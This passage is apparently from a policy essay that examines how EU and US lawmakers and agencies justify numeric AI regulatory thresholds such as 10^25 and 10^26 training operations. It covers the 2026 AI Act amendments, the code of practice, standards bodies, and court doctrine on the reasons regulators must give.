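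The Commission may now supply a fuller explanation. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) include a part headed "Rationale, approach". Guidelines help companies work out whether the law covers them, but any reason that first appears there is a justification written two years after the legislators adopted the list.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. In recital 40, the legislators explained that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that complying without them would cost too much.

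This is a reason for changing the date, but it has no bearing on whether Annex III lists the right uses. The regulation leaves that list unchanged. When the rules apply, the impact assessment behind most of the list will be more than six years old.

The reasons for the exact dates are weaker. The legislators called the gap between the two dates "consistent with" the one in the original Act, but the original gap was twelve months and the new one is eight. The Commission had wanted the rules to start when standards or other support became available, with a final date in case they never did. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Recital 40 mentions legal certainty in general terms but does not compare the two approaches.

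In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, which criticizes the Act as too demanding, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real". This fairly describes the postponement, but the legislators also changed which systems the Act covers, in ways the Commission had not proposed.

| Change | Reason in the recitals | Commission's 2025 proposal | Saving estimated in 2025 |
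|---|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk rules | Standards, guidance and authorities are late | Later start, tied to the availability of standards | €68–204 million a year |
| Softer duty on companies to train staff about AI | The strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones | Move the duty to governments and the Commission | €222.75 million a year |
| Simpler registration for systems exempted from the high-risk tier | Registration matters for accountability, but needs less detail | Abolish this registration | €148,500 a year |
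| Narrower definition of "safety component" | The old one was unclear and might cover too much | Keep the definition and issue guidelines | None |
| Machinery moved to its own safety rules | The two laws might overlap | Issue guidelines on the overlap | None |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | These tools have spread and cause severe harm | No ban | None |

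The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. In the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its proposal for the amending law, it described the changes as technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It had mainly relied on its own internal analysis, apart from its consultations. (The European Ombudsman and the EU's courts have had to deal with missing impact assessments for other laws.)

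This was doubtful even for the proposal, since the Commission could have compared a one-year delay with a two-year delay, or a delay for everyone with a delay for small companies. It fits the law that the legislators adopted much less well. The Commission had said that its amendments would not affect which systems the Act covered, but the new definition of "safety component" does, because it excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, provided that a failure would not endanger anyone.

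### What the savings were based on

The nearest substitute for an impact assessment is the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal. The staff conceded that there were "no reliable calculations" of businesses' compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. They still estimated that postponing the high-risk rules would save companies between €68 million and €204 million a year.

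They started from the 2021 impact assessment, in which their predecessors had put compliance at €100 million to €500 million a year and verification at about €100 million. They then assumed that both would cost 34 percent more without technical standards:

0.34 × (€100 to €500 million + €100 million) = €68 to €204 million

The 34 percent comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. It received 44 responses, and respondents could choose which sections to answer. On this question, 20 percent expected an increase of more than 80 percent, about 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, and about 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The remaining 40 percent could not give a figure.

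The staff did not show how they averaged these answers. Taking the middle of each range, and 80 for the highest, produces their result only if the companies that gave no figure count as expecting no increase at all:

0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 34

Leaving those companies out raises the average to about 57 percent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. Neither estimate is reliable, because the percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 15 companies, and nearly half of those surveyed had more than 750 employees. But because the staff published the answers as well as the total, a reader can see how much the estimate depends on one choice about missing data.

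The staff's overall estimate of savings, €297 million to €433 million a year, doesn't apply to the law as adopted. Most of the lower figure comes from removing companies' duty to train their employees about AI, which the staff valued by assuming an average cost of €1,000 per company. The legislators kept a softer version of that duty, so a reviewer who wants to compare the actual savings with the forecast would first have to recalculate the forecast.

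### The code of practice and its 5 to 15 providers

The methods for evaluating the most advanced general-purpose models are in the code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, in working groups on subjects such as risk assessment and mitigation. It published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

The chairs and vice-chairs published a statement with the final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with these models. They described several rounds of drafting, with feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts. They mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but did not name any. A reviewer who compares the drafts can see which requirements changed but has to look elsewhere for the reasons.

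The chairs wrote the rules on the assumption that "only about 5-15 providers" would have to follow them, and said they had repeatedly told this to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They assumed this because the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They thought the 10^25 threshold might have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years.

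The negotiations over the 10^25 threshold lacked this kind of statement. A reviewer can count the providers each year to check whether the code still applies to the group its drafters had in mind. The reviewer has to count providers, though, and the forecasts are of models. The assumption could hold with 200 models from 12 companies but fail with 40 models from 40 companies.

The chairs also said that if the group grew too large, the Commission could raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest their status, use measures other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the rules only against risks specific to the frontier. They did not say which of the code's requirements would become unreasonable for a sixteenth or fiftieth provider. A reviewer who finds 50 providers therefore knows that the assumption has failed, but not whether to exempt the smaller ones or simplify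 particular tests for them.

They recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also warned that the AI Office was so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. If that remains true, nobody may notice when the assumption fails.

### From the Act to a company's own test

The reasons for the timing of model evaluations are split between the code and each company's safety framework. Legislators required the evaluations in the Act without specifying when during development a company must run them. The code's drafters then required lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They explained in a recital that risk assessment should be continuous, and suggested that companies might base the trigger points on elapsed time, training compute, stages of development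 or the number of people with access. They did not set a particular interval or amount of compute, so each company must choose its own trigger points and justify them in its framework.

The drafters handled test results in the same way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to the final text, *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of their models has reached. They must then decide whether the risk in each tier is acceptable, with a safety margin for dangers the tests might have missed. Each company therefore sets its own threshold, the test result that triggers action.

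There are good reasons to let companies choose their own tests and thresholds. A company knows its own model better than a committee does, and methods for testing AI change so quickly that a test fixed in the code might be obsolete within a year. However, a company has an interest in choosing a lenient threshold, which makes the written justification more important.

The drafters asked companies to keep a better record than the legislators did. Companies must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind their forecasts of when a model will reach the next risk tier. When they update the framework, they must log what they changed and why, with a date and a version number. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, and keep records of their safety work for at least ten years. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary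 to reduce risks. An outside reviewer could therefore learn that a company must test its model at certain points without seeing the reasons for those points, which are in files held by the company and the AI Office.

The Act has always required one other public document, an assessment of whether a code is adequate. In 2026 the legislators removed the Commission's power to give a code general legal force by a formal act, on the grounds that codes of practice have limited legal effect, but they kept the duty to publish the assessment. A careful assessment could contain reasons that the drafters left out.

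### Why technical standards often lack reasons

Technical standards will contain most of the detail about testing high-risk systems. The Commission planned this in 2021 so that the law could state broad requirements while engineers worked out the methods and kept them current. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards. They missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, which is one reason for the postponement.

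Standards committees keep quite detailed records, including minutes, lists of formal resolutions and comment forms. When a committee at CEN-CENELEC, ISO or IEC circulates a draft, national standards bodies reply on a form with a row for each comment. In each row they identify the clause, explain their objection and propose new wording, and the committee enters its decision in the last column. These forms come close to what a reviewer needs because they connect each objection to a particular requirement, but the committee's answer may be only a word or two, such as "accepted" or "noted".

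Most of this material stays within the committees and their member national bodies. Outsiders can usually comment on a late draft through a national body, and they can buy the finished standard, but they can't normally read the minutes or the completed comment forms.

Finished standards often contain requirements without reasons, partly because of how committees write them. Committees phrase each requirement so that a tester can check it, and put any explanation in a note or an annex, which they can generally omit. They also work by consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues. Members must agree on a limit but not on the reason for it. One country may accept an error rate because it seems safe, and another because its manufacturers already achieve it. Writing down a common reason could restart the argument, as it could have for the negotiators who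 settled on 10^25.

A standards committee can choose to publish the reasons for its requirements. IEC 60601-1, the main safety standard for electrical medical equipment, has an annex explaining the requirements marked with an asterisk in the main text. One of these limits the leakage current through a device connected directly to the heart to 10 millionths of an ampere in normal use. In the annex, the committee estimated that this current has about a 0.2 percent chance of dangerously disturbing the heart. An engineer with better data can therefore recalculate the risk and argue for a different limit.

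The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works more openly. It is a federal agency, so people can request its documents under freedom of information law, and it posted the public comments on drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. The comments show what companies and researchers wanted, but not always why NIST accepted or rejected their advice. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so anyone looking for the reason behind a particular pass mark would again have to ask the company that set it.

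## What must a US agency explain when it picks a number?

When a US federal agency sets a threshold by regulation, it usually has to publish its reasons, and a company affected by the rule can ask a court whether those reasons are good enough. Congress described this duty in a few lines of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and judges worked out the details over the following decades, mostly in cases about more ordinary subjects than AI.

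In the United States Code, section 553 (*Administrative Procedure Act*) requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, take and consider public comments, and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Section 706 (*Scope of review*, 2011) requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Neither section mentions numbers or defines "arbitrary", and a paragraph might seem enough for a "concise" statement.

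### Only the reasons given at the time count

The oldest part of the doctrine predates the Act and comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the commission was reviewing plans to reorganize it. The commission found that they had acted honestly and paid a fair price. It still refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could, because it believed that courts had long forbidden such purchases. The justices found that courts had not forbidden them. The commission's lawyers also argued that its experience with reorganizations justified the order, but the justices would not uphold it on a ground the commission had not relied on when it issued the order.

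They reasoned that Congress had given this policy decision to the commission, so a court that upheld the order for some better reason would be making the decision itself.

The commission tried again and reached the same result, this time explaining from its own experience how managers can use their control of a reorganization to influence share prices. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order, adding that an agency must be clear enough that a court need not "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action". An agency that loses in court over a threshold may therefore be able to adopt the same number again with better reasons.

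In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Marshall (1971) applied the same principle to the documents behind a decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis, although Congress had forbidden this wherever a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. He never said why he thought there was none. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit. Marshall rejected these as after-the-fact justifications and sent the case back for review on the administrative record, meaning the material the Secretary had when he decided.

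Marshall did not require formal findings, because no statute in force at the time required them. But he warned that if the file did not show the Secretary's reasoning, the trial court could make officials testify about it. Courts normally avoid this. Officials who write down their findings when they make a decision are better protected, because a challenger then needs strong evidence of bad faith before a court will question them.

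In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider policy reasons that the department added nine months after its decision. The department's acting head had ended deportation protections for people brought to the country as children, on the grounds that the program was unlawful. Her successor kept that decision and gave the new reasons in a memorandum. An agency may explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but it cannot use new reasons to justify an old decision. If an American agency had set Europe's threshold of 10^25 and later explained it on a web page, a court would first ask whether the page explained the original reasons or gave new ones.

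### Showing the data and answering objections

In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set numerical limits for smoked fish to prevent botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning. Processors had to heat every fish to at least 180°F for 30 minutes if its salt content was 3.5 percent, or to 150°F if it was 5 percent. Nova Scotia Food Products said the heat would ruin its whitefish and did not comply, so the government took it to court.

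In *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp*, Judge Gurfein (1977) held the FDA's rule invalid for whitefish that was not vacuum-packed. The agency had kept no record while making the rule. One was compiled during the lawsuit, some six years later, from the agency's files and participants' memories. It included scientific studies that the FDA said it had relied on but had never shown to the industry. Gurfein thought it made no sense to invite comments on research that commenters could not read. He allowed exceptions for trade secrets and national security, which could cover much of the evidence about dangerous AI models.

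The company also wanted to prove that the FDA's experiments were unrealistic because researchers had injected the fish with many millions of bacterial spores, far more than occur in nature. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and Gurfein agreed with that decision because a court reviews a rule on the agency's record. If the FDA had disclosed the experiments when it proposed the rule, the company could have raised the objection then, and the agency would have had to address it.

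The FDA had left other objections unanswered. Another federal agency, the Bureau of Commercial Fisheries, had suggested setting separate limits for each species and using salt and nitrite so that processors could lower the temperature. The FDA already allowed something similar for chub, another fish. It acknowledged the idea of separate limits but never answered the suggestion about nitrite or the claim that the heat would make whitefish unsaleable. The record contained only eight cases of botulism from smoked whitefish since 1899, all from vacuum-packed fish, and the industry had stopped vacuum packing. Gurfein accepted that the FDA could put public health ahead of an industry's survival, but it had to say that it was doing so.

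Gurfein drew on *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a dispute over a limit on dust from new cement kilns. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set the limit at 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material, partly because a kiln it tested had emitted only 0.20. The agency released the details of the test after the rule was final. An engineer then recalculated the result as about 0.40 pounds, which would mean the kiln used to show the limit was achievable had exceeded it. The EPA added his analysis to the file without replying, and the appeals court sent the case back for an answer. The judges expected a reply only to critics who show why a mistake might change the result.

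The Supreme Court applied this duty strictly in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had written a plan to reduce pollution that drifts across state lines, basing its emission limits on which controls would be cost-effective across 23 states. Commenters asked what would happen to the limits if some states dropped out. Courts later blocked the plan in 12 of the 23. The EPA had said that the plan could continue with fewer states, but had not explained why the same limits would still be appropriate. The justices voted five to four to suspend the plan while the lawsuit continued. The dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly, and thought that the limits did not depend on the number of states.

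An AI threshold can depend on the same kind of assumption. If an agency justifies a threshold of 10^26 by the cost of regulating about ten companies, and commenters predict that the threshold will soon cover fifty, the agency should explain whether it would still choose 10^26.

### From the facts to the choice

An agency can disclose all its evidence and still fail to explain why the evidence leads to its decision. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to rely mostly on belts that drivers could easily detach, and the agency said it could not reliably predict that these would raise seatbelt use by even five percentage points.

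In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. Even if the agency was right about detachable belts, that justified barring carmakers from using them to satisfy the rule, but not giving up on airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Yet the agency had not written a sentence about requiring airbags alone. The Court demanded a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a phrase many later courts have used to judge agencies' explanations.

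An agency does not have to discuss every imaginable alternative. Airbags were hard to ignore because they were already one of the two ways to comply. For a threshold of 10^26, one comparable alternative is probably 10^25, which the European Union already uses. Another is combining compute with tests of a model's capabilities, because the literature on compute thresholds discusses it so often.

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for AI, officials sometimes have to act on judgment. The justices accepted this, and also that serious doubts about whether a rule works can justify repealing it. But officials can't simply recite "substantial uncertainty"; they have to describe the evidence they have and generally explain why they are acting before looking for more. In this case, the agency had surveys in which drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers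 with manual ones. It could argue that those drivers were unusual, but it had to explain how that supported its conclusion.

An agency must also explain why it changes a threshold. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes how the Federal Communications Commission changed its policy on isolated swearwords in broadcasts. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 2009. The Court said that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing its position and have good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that these are better than the old reasons. It may have to explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied on the old policy.

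Suppose an agency finds in 2027 that several models trained with just over 10^26 operations can help people make biological weapons. If it raises the threshold to 10^27 in 2030, it will probably have to explain what happened to that danger. An agency that made no such finding would have less to explain. Officials who expect to change their minds therefore have some incentive to write vaguely, although vague reasons also make the agency more likely to lose a lawsuit over the original threshold.

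### How much freedom an agency has in drawing a line

None of these decisions requires an agency to prove that its number is the best one. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), telephone companies challenged thresholds for how much competition a local carrier had to face before it could price some services more freely. The appeals court in Washington held that the FCC had to explain how the threshold it chose related to the problem it was trying to solve, but did not have to find the optimal threshold.

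*Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, by Orbea and Froude, is mainly about agencies that use AI to write rules, but it quotes a similar standard from *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In that case, Chief Justice Roberts wrote of officials making policy choices "within the range of reasonable options". An agency setting a threshold must therefore show that its number lies in a reasonable range and that it chose the number by reasoning. A challenger who merely prefers another number in that range will lose.

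Courts allow this freedom because Congress gave the decision to the agency, which usually knows more about the subject than a judge does. They tend to defer especially to an agency's scientific predictions. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what a statute means, so an agency has to be more careful if its statute doesn't clearly allow it to regulate by training compute.

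The agency also has to admit when the evidence doesn't settle the number. Gurfein quoted a 1974 decision on asbestos limits, in which the judges said that if the facts alone don't provide the answer, an agency "should so state" and then identify the considerations that persuaded it. For an AI threshold, that could mean admitting that it chose 10^26 over 8 × 10^25 only for convenience.

A court can reject an agency's reasonable choice if the stated reason for it is false. In *Department of Commerce*, the Supreme Court agreed that the government could reasonably ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. But it sent the decision back because the evidence suggested that the official explanation, a need for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, was contrived. If officials picked 10^26 to win over AI companies but wrote that they had derived it from research on biological weapons, a court that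 found the real reason in emails in the record could reject a threshold they might otherwise have defended.

### A hypothetical rule at 10^26

Suppose Congress tells an agency to require safety tests for AI models that "may pose a serious risk to public safety", and lets the agency decide which models those are. The agency proposes a threshold of 10^26 operations. One commenter asks for 10^25. Another points out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability. A biologist warns that specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The following explanation would probably fail:

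> Training compute is closely related to AI models' capabilities. After considering all comments, the agency concluded that a threshold of 10^26 operations strikes the right balance between safety and innovation. This threshold is consistent with earlier federal policy. Because there is substantial uncertainty in this field, the agency will continue to monitor developments.

A judge would have to guess why the agency chose 10^26. The relationship between compute and capability is a reason to base the threshold on compute, but it supports 10^25 just as well. The earlier federal policy is President Biden's order, which did not explain the number and is no longer in force. The agency says it considered the comments but answers none of them, and it mentions uncertainty without describing any evidence.

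A second version, with invented figures, would probably pass:

> The agency uses training compute because developers can estimate it before training begins. It examined 60 models' test results, which it published with the proposal. Nine of the 14 models above 10^26 operations gave substantial help with a dangerous task, as did two of the 38 models between 10^25 and 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would catch those two, but would also require testing 36 others at about $2 million each. A threshold of 10^27 would miss six of the nine. The evidence supports any threshold from about 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the agency chose 10^26 because developers already use that figure to comply with California law. Because algorithms are improving, the agency will review the threshold within two years. Training compute is a poor guide to the danger of specialised biology models, which the agency will address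 in a separate rule.

Critics could still object that 60 models are too few, or that saving $72 million doesn't justify missing two dangerous ones. A court would probably leave both judgments to the agency, since it published the data, compared the obvious alternatives and acknowledged the drawbacks of its choice. The agency's decision would be harder to defend if a commenter had shown that the tests were faulty and the agency had not replied.

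Promising to review the threshold addresses a serious objection, that better algorithms will make the number outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only about 1.25 × 10^25 after 27 months, and models with that capability could fall well below the threshold.

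The agency could probably win with less than this. Under *State Farm*, courts will uphold an unclear explanation if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. The agency need not estimate the full range of acceptable thresholds or set a date for a review, though both would be very useful to someone reviewing the rule ten years later. Courts examine a rule only if somebody sues. A company just below the threshold has little reason to sue, and members of the public who think the threshold is too high may struggle to show that it harms them personally, as federal courts require. They can at least petition the agency to change the rule, since section 553 gives any "interested person" that right.

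### Who does not have to explain

Most American compute thresholds so far have come from bodies that this doctrine does not fully reach.

| Who sets the threshold | Duty to invite comments and publish reasons | Can a court test the reasons? | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency under the ordinary rules | Yes | Yes | The hypothetical rule above |
| Legislature | No | Barely | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
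| President | No | Not under the Administrative Procedure Act | The 2023 executive order |
| Agency performing a military or foreign affairs function | Not under section 553 | Usually | None identified |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, when it controls exports | No | Not under the Administrative Procedure Act | The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule |

Gurfein called a legislature's freedom to give no reasons a "prerogative of obscurantism" that agencies do not quite share. When a company claims that an economic law treats it unfairly, courts generally uphold the law if they can think of a rational reason for the distinction, even one that no lawmaker had in mind. Under *Chenery*, courts cannot uphold an agency's decision for a reason the agency did not give. A court could therefore invent a justification for California's 10^26, but not for the same number in the hypothetical federal rule.

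State agencies can also have to explain their choices. In California, an agency that adopts a regulation normally has to publish a statement of reasons and explain why it rejected reasonable alternatives. The legislature dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General adjust SB 53's coverage, which would have required someone to explain the threshold.

The president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), so President Biden could set three thresholds in his order without explaining them. An agency that carries out such an order may have to give its own reasons. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 relied on the Defense Production Act, which replaces section 553 with a separate procedure. That procedure would have required the department to take comments for at least 30 days and publish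 written responses with the final rule, including a response to anyone who had asked why the threshold was 10^26. The department never finished the rule.

The United States Code exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from section 553, so an agency can issue them without a comment period or a statement of basis and purpose. These rules are still subject to section 706, so a court may ask whether they are arbitrary, though it may have a thinner record to work with. Some courts also refuse to apply the foreign affairs exception unless public comment would have clearly undesirable international consequences. A law review article, *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, accepts that government has to work quickly and cheaply, but argues for balancing this against the public's interest in taking part early. An agency that regulates AI for national security would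 probably be tempted to claim the exception, but it would have difficulty if the rule mostly required American companies to test products they sell to Americans.

Export controls have the broadest exemption. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress excluded them from section 553 and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. The exemption covered the AI Diffusion Rule, so a developer who thought its threshold was arbitrary could not have challenged the reasoning in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. It could have argued only that the Bureau of Industry and Security had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The exemption also covers the November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres, so a company cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to make the bureau justify in court what it counts as "significant" computing power.

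## What reasons does EU law require, and which papers can the public see?

Unlike American legislators, the EU's legislators must explain a number when they enact it. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, requires every legal act to state its reasons. The duty covers both general laws that the Parliament and Council adopt and decisions that the Commission sends to a single company. A court can annul an act if the reasons are inadequate. In the AI Act, the legislators gave their reasons in the recitals.

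Article 296 requires very little explanation for a number in a general law. Challengers have had more success arguing that the institutions could not show which facts they had relied on.

### Why a law needs fewer reasons than a decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set a demanding standard for individual decisions in *Technische Universität München* (1991). A German university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and asked for the customs exemption for scientific instruments. The Commission refused because its advisers thought a European company made an equivalent microscope. The court struck down the refusal because the Commission had just followed its advisers, without evidence that they knew enough about the university's fields of research. The Commission had also given the university no chance to put its case and had not explained its decision adequately. The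 court held that procedure matters most when an institution has a lot of discretion. The institution must examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons.

A general law needs much less explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), held that legislators need only state the general situation that led to the law and its general objectives. If the main aim is clear, it would be "excessive" to require reasons for each technical choice. The difference makes some sense, because a university that has lost an exemption needs to know why to decide whether to sue, while a law may contain hundreds of technical choices, many of them the result of bargaining.

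The AI Act's recital on compute is probably enough for Article 296, even though it doesn't mention 10^25.

The stricter standard would apply when a provider argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, it has to explain why, and it will probably have to discuss what the model can do. A reviewer could eventually learn more about whether 10^25 is a sensible threshold from a collection of these decisions than from the Act, provided the Commission doesn't redact the useful parts as trade secrets.

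### The facts behind a number

Spain won its case against the Council's 2004 reform of cotton subsidies, although it lost its argument about reasons. The reform tied 35 percent of the old aid to growing cotton and paid the rest regardless of what farmers grew. The 35 percent was meant to stop other crops from replacing cotton, but Spain argued that it was too little.

The Council defended the figure with a table from the Commission. In Spain, a hectare of cotton would bring in €750 from sales and €1,039 in aid, and would cost €1,045 to produce:

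750 + 1,039 − 1,045 = €744

This was more than the €334 for durum wheat but less than the €914 for maize. But the Commission had left out the cost of permanent labour, including the work of farmers and their families. Spain put the full cost at €1,861.81 or more, which turns the profit into a loss of about €73. The Commission replied that the labour figures varied inexplicably between regions and were hard to divide among a farm's crops.

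Without deciding whose figures were right, the judges held that labour costs were obviously relevant, however awkward to calculate, and that institutions must at least be able to set out clearly the basic facts behind a measure. Nobody had studied the effect on ginning plants either. These plants process raw cotton, and cotton farmers need one nearby because they can't transport raw cotton far. The judges annulled the scheme but kept it in effect until the Council replaced it. In 2008 the Council adopted a new scheme after studies of the effects, and kept the 35 percent share. As with the American commission in *Chenery*, better support allowed the Council to keep much the same result.

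EU judges are more willing than American judges to accept explanations given after a measure is adopted. The Commission explained at the hearing which labour costs it had counted, and the judges took this into account. Institutions can prove in court what they knew, as long as the information was available when they adopted the measure. This helps their lawyers more than it helps later reviewers, because nobody has to assemble the evidence unless somebody sues.

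In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted very little evidence of this kind. The EU had limited MMT, a manganese additive for petrol, to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. In its impact assessment, the Commission had proposed no limit. A committee of the Parliament had wanted a complete ban but gave no scientific basis for it. Afton, which made MMT, asked the institutions for the scientific evidence behind the limit, but the documents it received contained no scientific information about the additive's risks.

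During the case, the Parliament pointed to a workshop at which Afton had spoken and to a study by Canadian carmakers. The Council cited older research on health and exhaust systems. The judges concluded that nobody could say the legislators had ignored these documents, because they were public. This inference is weak, since a study can be public even if no legislator has read it.

Afton also complained that the particular limits had no scientific basis. The judges answered that because the harm itself was uncertain, more precise information about the right limit could not exist. They also gave weight to the limit being temporary. The Commission had to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012, and the legislators had provided for revising the limit afterwards. Under this ruling, scientific uncertainty makes a limit easier to defend, at least when the limit protects health or the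 environment.

The court was stricter with a number in 2024. The EU had required haulage companies to bring their lorries back to base every eight weeks. The Commission had not proposed this or covered it in its impact assessment. Parliament and the Council added it during negotiations. The judges annulled the requirement because the legislators had not shown that they had enough information to judge whether it was proportionate, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024).

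EU legislators can pass a law without an impact assessment if the situation requires it and they have enough information from other sources. The Court of Justice of the EU held this when it rejected the Czech Republic's challenge to a ban on private ownership of certain semi-automatic guns (*The Court of Justice dismisses the action of the Czech Republic*, 2019). The EU had adopted the ban after terrorist attacks in Europe without an impact assessment, but legislators had an evaluation of the existing law, nine other studies and several rounds of consultation.

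### A challenge to 10^25

A company's options depend on whether it objects to the Act, to a later change or to a decision about its own model.

| | The 10^25 threshold in the Act | A delegated act changing it | A decision about one provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts it | Parliament and Council | Commission; Parliament or the Council can veto it within three months, or six if they extend the period | Commission |
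| Can a provider challenge it directly? | No, but it can attack the threshold when it challenges a decision that applies it | Probably, within about two months of publication | Yes, within about two months of notification |
| Reasons required | General situation and aims | The same, with a link to the state of the art | An answer to the provider's main arguments |

The first route is closed partly because the period for challenging the Act directly ended in 2024. Even before then, a company would have had to show that the threshold affected it in a way that distinguished it from everyone else. Afton could not show this merely by belonging to a small group of producers, so it had to start in a British court and have that court refer the question to the EU court in Luxembourg.

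If the Commission fined a company for failing to report a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, the company could argue that the threshold is invalid. Its best precedent would be the ruling on lorries. The Commission's 2021 proposal and impact assessment contained no compute threshold, and the negotiators reduced the figure from 10^26 to 10^25 in the last days of bargaining. The company would ask the institutions to show how many models they had expected to cover, at what cost, and why they thought models above 10^25 were more dangerous than those below.

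The institutions would rely on Afton because the technology was changing quickly, scientists disagreed about the risks, and the legislators called the threshold "initial" and allowed for changes to it. They could also cite public research linking compute to capability and public estimates of the compute behind GPT-4. A provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, whereas Afton could not escape the limit by proving that its additive was safe. The threshold would probably survive, but its weakest point is the legislators' own statement that thresholds should be strong predictors of systemic risk. Judges could test the number against that statement, much as they used the aim of keeping cotton profitable in the cotton case.

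### A challenge to a new threshold

A delegated act would be easier to challenge. The Commission may amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so it could justify moving to 10^26 by showing that the most advanced models now use far more compute. It would have difficulty justifying the change if its real reason was that the AI Office had too few staff to supervise fifty providers. That may be a good reason to change the law, but the legislators did not give the Commission power to change the threshold for that reason.

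The Commission would also need to know what 10^25 represented in 2023. The legislators didn't record in the Act where the threshold stood relative to the frontier, so to keep it in the same relative place, the Commission would have to work out its original position from old estimates of a few models' training compute.

The Council of the European Union's November 2023 draft would have given national governments more control over updates to the threshold. It provided for updates by implementing act, on which a committee of national officials normally votes, whereas the final Act provides for a delegated act, on which national experts only advise. The Council's presidency told governments that it intended to insist on implementing acts throughout the law but might have to concede some to Parliament, and asked which they considered critical. Any surviving replies would show whether governments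 considered the implementing act for the threshold critical.

Providers can also dispute how the Commission measures them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms pay a supervisory fee that depends on their number of users. The Commission estimated the number of users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from other companies' data and described its method in annexes to the fee decisions. In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled those decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025), the method was an essential part of setting the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The judges left the decisions in effect for up to twelve months after the rulings became final to give the Commission time to correct the procedure.

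Meta and TikTok's victory over DSA fees was mostly procedural. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges accepted that the Commission could use one common method for all platforms. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, noted that the judges did not settle whether relying on other companies' data was fair.

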